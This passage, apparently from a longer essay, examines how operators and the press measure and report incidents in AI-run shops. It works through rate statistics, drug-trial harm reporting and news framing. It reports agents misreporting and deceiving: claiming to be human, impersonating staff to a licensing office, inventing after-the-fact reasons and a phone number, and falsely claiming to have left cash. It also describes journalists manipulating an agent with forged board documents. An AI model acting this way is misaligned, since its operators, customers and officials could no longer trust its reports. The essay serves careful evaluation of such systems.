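Even these intervals are too narrow for most shops. They assume that incidents are independent, but an agent rereads its own notes and can repeat a bad idea for days. They also assume that someone chose to count this type of incident before it happened. Nobody had planned to count claims of being human, and readers know about the episode only because it occurred, so the low end of the interval could be closer to zero.

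The same uncertainty affects comparisons. If a shop has one incident in the month before a software change and none in the month after, the change may have done nothing, because a single incident had a 50% chance of falling in the first month anyway. If the shop has six incidents and the change did nothing, the chance that all six would fall in the first month is only 1 in 64.

#### What zero incidents can show

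An operator who checks n cases and finds no incidents can still put an upper limit on the rate. If each case has a probability p of containing an incident, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no incident occurs in n independent requests, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 refund requests without an incident, the rate is probably below 1%, but after only 30 it could be as high as 10%.

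When a detector misses some incidents, the effective sample size is n multiplied by the detector's sensitivity, so more cases are needed. Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts with no detected flaws if people catch 80% of the flaws, and about 120 if a model catches half.

Andon Labs also reported several zeros. For example, no operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep its CEO agent in months of working together. This is reassuring, but Andon Labs again left out the exposure. Here that is the number of times the CEO refused something, since an agent has little reason to sidestep a CEO that has just said yes. Zero attempts in 30 refusals would still be consistent with agents sidestepping up to 10% of refusals, and zero in 300 with up to 1%.

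### Estimating the incidents nobody found

If two detectors search the same logs separately, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose staff find 20 incidents, an oversight model finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The model found half of the staff's incidents. If it also finds half of all incidents, its 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = first count × second count ÷ overlap

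Together the two detectors found 25 different incidents, so about five are still missing. The formula works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that an incident found by one is no easier for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the blatant incidents and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The results from Mohl and colleagues make it possible to test the formula, because human graders also checked the transcripts. Here it is for each of their four types of flaw:

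| Flaw | GPT-5.4 found | Claude Sonnet 4.6 found | Both found | Estimated total | Humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 52 | 32 | 31 | 54 | 62 |
| Unclear answer format | 14 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Guessable answers | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| Broken tools | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The estimate is too low every time, so an operator should treat it as a minimum. For leaked answers, it implies that the two models together missed only one case, when they had missed nine.

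A person and a model probably search for incidents more independently than two models with the same prompt, so Andon Labs's staff and oversight models were a suitable pair. But the staff would have to search before seeing the models' reports, and Andon Labs would have to publish which incidents each found.

### What drug trials report about harms

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects, which can be rare, unexpected and embarrassing for the company paying for the trial. CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials, has separate guidance on harms. In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to distinguish harms they assessed systematically, by checking every patient in the same way (for example, with a questionnaire about sleep), from harms they learned of only because a patient happened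 to mention them.

Finding zero incidents means little unless someone checked for them systematically. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, in which researchers looked for thyroid cancer and found none among 4,717 treated patients. Because they looked, we can use the rule above to estimate that the rate over the trial was probably below about 0.06%. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against the word "safe", which can hide how little anyone checked.

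Most of the incidents in the AI-run shops were recorded because customers or staff noticed something odd and the company wrote it up, much like harms that patients happen to mention. The daily question that Andon Labs asked its agents is closer to a systematic check because every agent gets it, but the company published no count of the answers.

Some of the guidance carries over directly:

- Researchers should say whether they count people affected or events. If an agent gives 40 unjustified discounts and 30 go to the same customer, then 40 discounts and 11 customers are both correct.
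- They should look for long enough. One trial checked for a clotting disorder in the first five days after surgery, although it appears five to 14 days after treatment starts. Andon Labs found that its agents' language seemed to grow more extreme over time, so a one-week pilot could miss this.
- They should report every harm, including those they don't blame on the treatment, and say who decided on the cause. Andon Labs classed the $5 MacBooks as a scaffolding failure, because the software showed the agent only users' names. That seems fair, but the company built the software and also judged the cause.

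Guidance alone doesn't fix the problem. Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that 9% to 69% of trials followed the earlier 2004 version of the guidance, depending on the item. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials in leading journals. In 28% of the trials, the researchers gave no details of how they collected data on harms, and in 89% they didn't say who decided whether the drug had caused the harms.

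A shop could follow the same guidance with a short table. This one is for an invented 12-week pilot:

| Incident | How the operator looked | Exposure | Found | Rate, with 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale below cost without approval | Software checked every sale | 1,200 sales | 6 | 0.5% (0.2% to 1.1%) |
| False statement about an order | A person checked answers against the order record | 200 answers | 0 | Below 1.5% |
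| Agent claimed to be human | Nobody looked; a customer reported it | Unknown | 1 | Not calculated |

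## Choosing and writing up the episodes to publish

An incident that happened once has no useful rate, but it may be the most important result of a pilot, and it may be the only one outsiders remember. Many people who couldn't name a sales figure from any of these shops have probably heard of the vending machine AI that claimed to be human. The operators picked such stories from logs that outsiders haven't read, so readers depend on how the operators chose them and what they left out.

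### The best-known episodes

The strangest episode of Project Vend's first phase began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025. Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it announced that it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

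Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, and an explanation that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Two other famous stories come from a single Happy Hour at an office machine. When a customer found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first treated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but when Ben told it to do the math correctly, it agreed to $50,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The same agent added a Tesla Cybertruck to another customer's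 bill for $1, next to three tungsten cubes for $3.

In phase two, an engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for a large purchase of onions in January, and Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee stopped the deal by citing a 1958 ban, which Anthropic identifies as the Onion Futures Act.

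When the baristas at the Stockholm café told Mona that they had no stove to cook its 120 eggs on, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". According to the company post that Willison quoted, these included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and some industrial-sized trash bags.

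### Eight stories from each shop

Suppose two office shops have 5,000 conversations each, with strange episodes in ten of them at shop A and 100 at shop B. If each operator publishes the eight strangest, a reader comparing the two reports can't see that strange episodes are ten times as common at shop B.

Knowing the number of conversations wouldn't help, because eight divided by 5,000 is 0.16% for both shops. That is close to the true rate for A but only about a twelfth of the true rate for B.

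B's eight would probably be somewhat stranger, because its operator had more to choose from. Imagine a scale of oddness from 0 to 100, with each shop's episodes spread evenly along it. The eight strangest of ten would score about 59 on average, and the eight strangest of 100 about 96. But this doesn't reveal the rate either. A third shop, C, could have A's low rate and ten times as many conversations:

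| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a strange episode | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Strange episodes | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Episodes published | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average oddness of those eight | 59 | 96 | 96 |

A shop can produce the most extreme stories just by staying open longer or having more customers. Adding a sentence to each report with the number of strange episodes and the number of conversations would fix most of this problem. Publishing a few episodes picked at random from the list would also let readers see a typical one.

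Andon Labs included eight numbered examples in its 2025 safety report. Anthropic ended its phase two stories by mentioning "many other such stories", including attempts by staff to buy gold bars below the market price. Neither company said how many episodes it had chosen from.

#### How operators choose

Andon Labs has been fairly open about its habits. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode recorded around the time the café opened, co-founder Lukas Petersson said that staff used to go through simulated runs by asking a model to look for anything interesting they could tweet about. The other co-founder, Axel Backlund, thought the company was probably missing some things in the logs from its real shops.

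Petersson also said that a worrying behaviour interests him less if newer models show it less. That makes sense for a company that wants to warn people about what is coming. But a reader who hears only about the behaviours that are getting worse may conclude that every worrying behaviour is getting worse.

Operators also choose what to show within an episode. Andon Labs left out messages it considered irrelevant. This is reasonable, since few people would read a whole week of Slack, but it can change how strange the agent looks. In the Happy Hour messages, the agent gives customers scores such as "Trust: 10/10" because a customer had asked it to put the scores in every message. Andon Labs explains this in a note above the excerpt. Without the note, readers might think the agent had invented its own system for rating people.

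The Hall of Shame is also selective, since it holds only purchases that arrived and looked silly. It leaves out the milk Mona ordered in the right amount and the bread it forgot to order. Mona's five missed wholesaler deadlines probably caused the café more trouble than the gloves did. According to PYMNTS, Mona also impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department. Most people would consider that more serious than ordering too many napkins, though less funny.

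### Notional and actual losses

The $49,000 that Andon Labs called a direct loss on the credit deal is notional, because the seven machines had sold little more than $14,000 of goods and could not have honoured the credit.

The size of a notional loss depends on what the operator assumes would have happened next. There are at least four candidates for the credit deal and the Happy Hour around it:

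- Ben's credit minus the $1,000 he was supposed to pay comes to $49,000.
- If he had spent that credit at normal prices, and the goods had cost the shop 70 cents for every dollar of sales, the loss would have been $34,300.
- During the Happy Hour everything cost $1, so the same credit could have bought 49,000 items of any kind, including Cybertrucks.
- The agent itself estimated that the goods in all the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue.

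The most the shop could actually lose was much lower, because unless Andon Labs chose to cover the debt, the shop couldn't lose more than its cash and stock. In the same message, the agent gave the shop's balance as about $1,001 and described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. But Ben was paying with credit the agent had just given him, so if the balance included his payment, the shop may really have had about $1.

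Andon Labs doesn't say whether the orders the agent later cancelled included Ben's credit, or whether any customer had already bought something for $1. The company could have settled this by giving the actual loss.

Here are the same estimates for all the episodes:

| Episode | Notional loss | Actual loss | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue blazer | None | None reported | Claudius adopted the April Fool's explanation |
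| Credit deal | $49,000, as Andon Labs counted it | Probably close to nothing | Someone questioned the Happy Hour, and the agent cancelled orders |
| Cybertruck | The price of the truck, less $1 | Probably nothing | The same cancellation |
| Onion contract | $60, if onions reached $0.80 a pound | Nothing | An employee cited the law |
| 120 eggs | None | About $42, at an assumed 35 cents an egg | The baristas refused to cook them |

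The $0.80 price is the top of the range Seymour found for bulk onions. The contract could easily have gone in the shop's favour, so calling it a financial blunder would miss the point that neither agent checked whether it was legal.

Of the five episodes, only the eggs clearly cost the business money, and the amount was small. The $106 that Mona wasted on delivery fees makes a much duller story, though it is more than twice the assumed price of the eggs.

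Notional losses still belong in a report because they show what could happen to a shop if nobody were checking. The clearest way to distinguish them from actual losses is by the verb. For example, an agent "agreed to" give away $49,000 of credit, while a shop "lost" $106 on delivery fees.

### What one episode can establish

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg defended the study of single cases. He argued that one case can refute a general claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The blue blazer episode refutes the claim that a shop agent will always know it is a piece of software, and it does so without a second example or a measure of how often such episodes occur.

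Flyvbjerg also argued that a well-chosen case can support a general claim. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling many workplaces, since damage there would make damage at less careful workplaces very likely. He called this a critical case.

Project Vend is only partly a critical case. The shop was given its space, a partner did the restocking and the business was simple, so failure there looks like a bad sign for harder conditions. But its customers were AI researchers who enjoyed tricking it, which most shops don't have to deal with. Success would have been more informative than failure, because an agent that served Anthropic employees for a month without giving an unjustified discount could probably cope with ordinary shoppers.

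Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, make a similar case for AI research. They list Project Vend among tests in which an agent attempts a long, messy, real task once or a few times, and people judge it mostly by reading the logs. In their own test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, and the app is available there, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form. Earlier in the same run, it had asked for help when it couldn't find some login details. A pass-or-fail score would have left out both details.

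They are just as clear about the limits of such tests. Results can vary more between two runs of one agent than between two different agents, so the tests can't rank models. A single success or failure also reveals little about a typical attempt.

#### Seeing how it happened

Good narratives also show the steps that led to an event. Soon after Andon Market opened, visitors found it closed at the weekend. Luna said it was closing at weekends to give the team a break. But in the podcast, Backlund said that Luna had scheduled staff for the weekend with its scheduling tool, lost track of the tool, and begun to manage the rota in its own text files, which became a mess. He thinks it then talked to the employees, decided to stay closed, and came up with the reason afterwards.

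A weekend sales figure would have shown only a zero. From the story, an operator can learn to measure the share of planned opening hours when the shop was open and how often the agent's notes disagree with the official schedule.

A narrative can also help explain a number, such as the high rate at which Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers. Backlund described Seymour starting out strict, Claudius replying that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour agreeing to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents would hold the same view. Backlund was speaking from memory, but his account suggests that the rate was high partly because Seymour gave in easily, not just because most customers deserved a refund.

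In medicine, a few cases have famously led to a count. In June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control reported a rare form of pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles, the first published description of what doctors later named AIDS. Five patients were enough to cause alarm because doctors knew that healthy young men almost never got this pneumonia. Nobody knows as much about what shop agents normally do, so it is harder to tell which odd message is an early sign of a wider problem.

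#### The limits of the blue blazer

Anthropic was careful with its best story, writing that it would not claim from one example that the future economy will be full of AI agents with identity crises. It did say the episode illustrated how unpredictable these models can be over long stretches of work. Anthropic did not find what triggered the episode, which supports that view, at least for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in this set-up.

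The set-up may have contributed to the episode. Claudius had instructions to use email but was really communicating through Slack, which Anthropic admits was somewhat deceptive. Claudius's own explanation is unreliable because it rested on a meeting that never happened. Like Luna's reason for the weekend closure, it sounds plausible only to someone who hasn't seen the records. An operator can quote such an explanation as part of the episode but shouldn't present it as the cause.

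An operator with a complete log could learn more by restoring the agent's notes and messages as they stood at noon on 31 March and letting the same model continue from there 100 times. If the agent claimed to be human in 30 of those runs, something in its notes or messages probably made the claim likely. If it never did, the original claim was a rare accident, with a probability of less than about 3% from that starting point. Neither result would show how often a shop gets into that state.

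Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a robot for Andon Labs when the battery ran low and the charger didn't work. The model wrote pages of despairing text, including a musical about its docking problems. Petersson said that when the company tried to reproduce the episode with later models, they did this to a much smaller extent. Including that follow-up makes the episode far more useful to readers deciding whether to worry about it.

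### Are the stories marketing?

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company behind it. He concedes that his writing about the shop helps with that marketing, and that the stunt may still be a preview of how ordinary businesses will work.

Andon Market's home page promotes the shop by naming four news outlets that have featured it, starting with *The New York Times*, which ran a front-page story.

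Andon Labs gives other reasons. Its safety report describes the aim as exposing safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson said that most people think AI is just chatbots, and a shop is something real to point to. In the podcast he added that the company wants to collect examples of how working for an AI can go badly, so that people can build later systems that treat their staff better.

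Both sides are probably right. Andon Labs tests models for the companies that build them, so a striking failure both supports its argument about safety and advertises its services. Petersson cheerfully said that the company chooses projects by asking what would be fun, and that its next type of business would be whatever tells the story best.

A marketing motive doesn't make the stories false. Ben got his $50,000 of credit whether or not the story brought Andon Labs any customers. But the motive does affect which episodes the company picks, so the best evidence that it isn't just marketing would be boring or embarrassing results. The safety report has both. Andon Labs saw no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers or refuse to be shut down, and it blamed its own software for letting customers impersonate an employee in the $5 MacBook trick.

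The missing counts are the evidence on the other side. When sceptics asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, Andon Market replied in its agent's name with a few examples the agent had chosen. A company with nothing to hide might do the same out of convenience, but the reply couldn't settle the argument.

A company's incentives may also change. Strange failures are useful publicity for a company that sells tests, but it benefits from keeping them quiet once it wants customers to trust its agents with a business, as Andon Labs now does with its Pion platform. Writing down the rule for selecting episodes before the shop opens would guard against both incentives.

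### A format for an episode record

*The CARE Guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) is a standard 13-item checklist for medical case reports on single patients. Under the checklist, a report should include a timeline, the other diagnoses considered, the treatment and any changes to it, what happened afterwards, and the limits of the case. It should also include the patient's own view where possible and confirm that the patient consented.

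Most of this also applies to a shop. The main gap is that CARE covers what is unusual about a case but not how many other cases the authors passed over. A doctor may have no way to know that number, but a shop operator has the whole log and can report both the selection rule and the number of similar cases.

Here is a format that combines the two, with the credit deal as an example of how much a good published account still leaves blank:

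| Field | What the operator writes | What Andon Labs published on the credit deal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Why this episode is in the report | No rule |
| Trigger | What happened just before, and whether anyone was testing the agent | A customer asked to buy credit for later |
| Timeline and log reference | Start and end times, with entry numbers | Messages in order, without times |
| Similar cases | How many the log contains, and how the operator searched | One other offer of cheap credit; no total |
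| Money lost | Actual and notional, in separate lines | $49,000, described as a direct loss |
| Who intervened | The person, the time and what they did | Someone questioned the Happy Hour; the agent asked for advice and cancelled orders |
| Cost to others | Time or money lost by customers, staff, suppliers or officials | Nothing |
| Possible causes | Each explanation considered, with the evidence | Models trained to be helpful chatbots |
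| Aftermath | What the operator changed, and whether it happened again | The cancellation |
| Ordinary day | The same facts for a day chosen by a fixed rule | Nothing |

The log reference matters because people retell episodes from memory. In Anthropic's account of the phase two election, the people overseeing the project had to take back control from Mihir, the employee whom Claudius had announced as CEO. In the podcast, Petersson remembered a man who convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. Petersson also recalled that a proposed name received 164,000 votes after someone convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported it. These could all come from one long, chaotic thread, but the two versions end differently.

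The entry on interventions should separate help the agent needed from help that any shop would need. Kapoor and colleagues recorded five interventions in their App Store test. They attributed four to Apple's rules or technical faults and one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They also said that classing a software crash as a technical fault was a judgement call, which lets readers disagree with that choice.

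Costs to other people are easy to forget because they don't appear in the shop's accounts. Willison enjoyed the café's stories but objected to the ones that wasted the time of people who had not agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. Mona also sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes. Including the suppliers' side might make these episodes less funny and lead an operator to check such emails before they go out.

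An account of an ordinary day gives readers something to compare the episode with. Anthropic's phase one report contains details that could go into one. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when somebody asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk, and refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. At Andon Market, a staff member told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is haggle with Luna and ask for discounts. The operator should choose the day by a rule, such as the same weekday one week earlier, because otherwise it may pick an unusually quiet day.

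A finished record can be short. This one is for an invented shop:

> **Agent claimed to be at reception.** We publish every incident with a severity score of 3, and this was one of two. On Tuesday 9 March 2027 at 16:10, the agent told a customer that it was standing at reception with her parcel (log entries 2,204 to 2,219). Nobody was testing the agent. A search of all 1,900 conversations found two similar claims, both milder. The shop lost no money and no deal was at stake, but the customer waited ten minutes until a clerk found the parcel in the storeroom. The agent had probably repeated a courier's message as its own. We now label courier messages, and the 600 conversations since then contain no such claim. On the previous Tuesday, the agent had 31 conversations, made 24 sales, refused one discount and had no incidents.

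## Checking what news coverage does with the results

Most people hear about an AI-run shop after several others have chosen what to pass on. The operator picks figures and episodes from its logs, a reporter picks from those, other outlets rewrite the article, and an editor adds a headline. At any of these steps, someone can leave out a figure's date or the related costs.

### Two headlines about one café

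In one week of May 2026, two outlets published conflicting headlines about the Stockholm café. On Tuesday, Landymore's article in Futurism had a headline about Google Gemini "Inexorably Driving It Out of Business". On Friday, PYMNTS published "Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed".

The two articles' sales figures are consistent. PYMNTS used the 44,000 SEK (about $4,659) from the first 14 days, which came from Andon Labs' own post, and its headline writer had no cost figure. Landymore used the Associated Press's slightly later total of $5,700 and compared it with more than $16,000 of spending.

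Neither headline follows from its numbers. A business booms when its sales grow, and a single total for a café's first two weeks can't show growth. "Out of business" is a forecast that depends on how much of the $16,000 the café would have to spend again. If all of it was everyday spending over about three weeks, the remaining $5,000 would have lasted another week. If $13,000 of it went to one-off costs, the remaining money would have lasted five weeks even without any sales.

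Both articles are more balanced than their headlines. PYMNTS mentions the 120 eggs and the emails impersonating employees in the same sentence as the revenue, and Landymore calls Mona "admirably competent" at setting up the café. Landymore's headline now looks more accurate, since sales had fallen steeply by July, but it was a guess in May, and the café was open in November.

### The newsroom vending machine

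Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, hosted a vending machine in the newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished her full account. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to it and a touch-screen kiosk. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it herself and customers paid on the honor system.

In the first round, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was strict while only a few colleagues could message it. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also bought a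 PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away.

After a week, Anthropic brought in the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included the "CEO" agent Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long then sent it a PDF with false proof that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, along with forged notes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour discussed the documents with Claudius and accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

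#### How much did it lose?

Stern wrote that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first round, and that the newspaper returned the PlayStation. The description of *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, Stern's video about the same trial, puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. Both figures could be right. If the PlayStation cost $500 and the newspaper returned it after the first figure was recorded, a loss of $1,050 would have shrunk to $550. The second round of free snacks would then have increased it again.

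The figure got bigger as other sites retold the story. TechEBlog, a gadget site, wrote that the machine "quickly lost thousands of dollars", which is more than Stern ever reported. Futurism wrote that the disaster forced the team to end the trial after three weeks, but Stern wrote only that Andon Labs ended it.

Some outlets also drew broad lessons. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) advised people not to rush to hire an AI for this job unless they want to lose a lot of money. The test was harsher than what most shops would face. Anthropic's red team designed it to see what would go wrong, and the team's leader, Logan Graham, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one Claude's users get. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had seen.

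Still, WBUR's advice is reasonable. Customers of Andon Labs' other office machines also tried to trick the agents on most days, and Claudius gave in to a made-up rule and a forged document that almost anyone could have written.

#### What the incident databases record

The newsroom trial also appears in two public databases of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about harm from AI. Its entry, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, has a short summary, a reason for classing the event as an incident, and labels including the industry (consumer services), who suffered (business) and the type of harm (economic). AI wrote the summary and the reason, and the entry has a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

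The entry covers machines in "offices and newsrooms" together and gives losses of over $1,000. That figure almost certainly comes from the newsroom alone, but a reader could mistake it for Project Vend's total loss.

The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the trial as Incident 1313, with one news report attached. It names Anthropic as the developer, and Andon Labs and the *Journal* as both deployers and harmed parties. The database's editors wrote that the agent "reportedly" caused losses exceeding its initial budget, but gave no dollar amount. They dated the incident 18 December 2025, although the trial had begun a month earlier.

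Databases like these are useful for finding cases and the articles behind them, but they can't provide a rate, because neither entry records the exposure. The number of entries also depends on what journalists write about. Two rounds of free snacks, the forged board notes and some cash that Claudius falsely claimed to have left for a colleague were all recorded as one incident, because Stern described them in one article. Adding the two databases together would count that incident twice.

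Entries can even increase while shops are getting better, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 10 | 100 |
| Incidents | 40 | 200 |
| Incidents per shop | 4 | 2 |
| Share that journalists report | 10% | 5% |
| Database entries | 4 | 10 |

The database grows from four entries to ten, but each shop has half as many incidents.

### Did an AI fire a worker?

In August 2026, Andon Market's agent Luna became known as the first AI to fire a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. The Next Web and Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) give enough detail to show who did what:

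| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance policy | Luna |
| Gave warnings and arranged extra training for months | Luna |
| Lost track of the policy | Luna |
| Asked Luna to find the policy and reassess the worker | Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal, with a person to break the news | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation | Andon Labs |
| Carried out the dismissal | Andon Labs |

Most headlines left out what Andon Labs did. Pandey's was "AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time", and the summary underneath mentioned the human review. HR Katha's *AI manager fires first human employee at experimental San Francisco store* (2026) has "fires" in the headline and "recommended firing" in the line below it. The Next Web did better on its own page, where the headline mentions the reminder, but its shorter social media version doesn't. An Inc. article on the dismissal has the words "a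 real life terminator" in its web address.

This framing came from Andon Labs, which tweeted that "an AI boss has fired a human employee" and added that this was the first case it knew of. In a longer post, it explained that Luna had "needed a nudge from us". Pandey dropped the "it knew of" and simply called the case a "first". The summary of KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, does the same.

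The word "fired" is defensible, because a human manager who recommends a dismissal, gets it approved and leaves the conversation to someone else has fired the worker in the everyday sense. The headlines are more misleading about who took the initiative. Luna had let the lateness go on for months, so the worker would probably have kept the job for longer if Andon Labs hadn't stepped in. Barmann also had the impression that humans had led Luna to the decision. The headline "AI manager recommends firing late worker after a nudge from its operators" would have been accurate and only a little longer.

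The details also don't fit the harsh boss that the headlines suggest. One of the shop's employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". According to the Andon Labs post that Barmann summarises, the dismissed worker once bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission.

Lukas Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner and that the experiment hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless. He told Inc. that companies are increasingly training models to be more ruthless, which might lead to a future people don't want. The first remark is about what happened in the shop and the second is a prediction, so articles that quote only one of them can leave very different impressions, depending on which one.

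The OECD monitor's entry on the dismissal is *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). Its full title continues with "Leading to Financial Losses", which implies that the dismissal cost the shop money. It may well have saved money, since the worker's lateness kept customers out. The entry counts the shop's general losses as the harm. By that standard, every AI-run business that loses money is an incident, including all 15 in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench test.

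### Reporters who visited the shop

Reporters who visit a shop can see things the operator didn't choose to publish. SFGate's reporter, for example, found Andon Market empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September 2026. The $60,000 balance in the same article isn't a direct observation. According to Schäfer, such figures come from Andon Labs, which also publishes them on its website. Schäfer's figure of just under $62,000, taken from *Der Spiegel*, probably has the same origin, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

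One empty afternoon fits the sales data, though it could also be bad luck. Andon Market sold 800 items in roughly four months, or about 6.7 a day. If it opened for eight hours a day and sales were spread randomly, a reporter who stayed an hour had about a 43% chance of seeing no sale.

Axios visited in April, soon after the shop opened, and found that some customers had made a special trip because of the AI. The store lead said, "We're not pushing sales." Luna was instructed to make a profit, but a weak result may partly reflect staff who saw the shop as an experiment.

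Visits can also reveal conflicting details. Fortune reported in June that Luna had hired two full-time workers. In August, an employee told Pirate Wires that he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired before the dismissal. If the staff were part-time, the wage bill would be lower than an estimate based on two full-time jobs.

### What readers remember

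Communication researchers call a single case in a news story an exemplar and a figure for the whole group a base rate. An exemplification effect occurs when readers judge the group by the single case, even though the base rate is better evidence.

Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, showed 112 students in Germany a printed page from a website for rating professors. In one comment, a student described a fictitious professor as either always or never helpful, and added that the other 13 students found him either always or never helpful. Each participant saw one of the four combinations.

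The participants then estimated what students at the professor's university thought of him. The one student's opinion affected these estimates far more than the opinions of the other 13 did. Partial η², which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the variation a factor explains, was 0.71 for the one opinion and 0.11 for the other 13. The one student's opinion had less effect on the participants' own opinions of the professor (0.36) and on whether they would take his course (0.16).

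News stories probably have much smaller effects. Scherr and colleagues had tested nine versions of the page on 288 people and chosen the one with the largest gap between participants' own opinions and their estimates of other people's. Participants also learned about the 13 students only from the commenter, whom they may not have trusted. Bigsby and Bigman combined 26 studies with 5,480 participants and found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages with base rates or no exemplar, with a small to moderate average effect of 0.26.

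#### Memory after a day

Memory is different from persuasion, and the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann tested it in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024). The main experiment had 984 participants, according to their article republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Participants guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. For one product they first read a statistic summarising many reviews, for another they read a story about a single review, and for a third they read nothing. They guessed again a day later.

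| | Shift in belief at once | Shift a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | about 20 points | about 5 points |
| Story | about 18 points | about 12 points |

A story about one review influenced people almost as much as a summary of many reviews, and a day later the story had more than twice the summary's effect. If news works the same way, someone who read about the café would remember the 120 eggs better than the 44,000 SEK the next day.

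Graeber and colleagues also found that people remembered statistics better with some context, and that stories lost their advantage when participants saw many similar ones. A journalist can use the first finding by including how many people tested the machine and for how long. For example, "nearly 70 journalists spent three weeks trying to trick a vending machine, and it gave its stock away twice" is as easy to remember as the Soviet vending machine, and readers also learn how hard people were trying.

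#### Whether corrections work

A correction further down an article may not undo the effect of its headline. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated how many analysts had rated each of four invented companies positively. For each company they saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story supporting it. For two of the four, they then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so they should have ignored it. Their estimates for those two were still off by 4.2 percentage points when they had read a story, compared with about 1 point without one.

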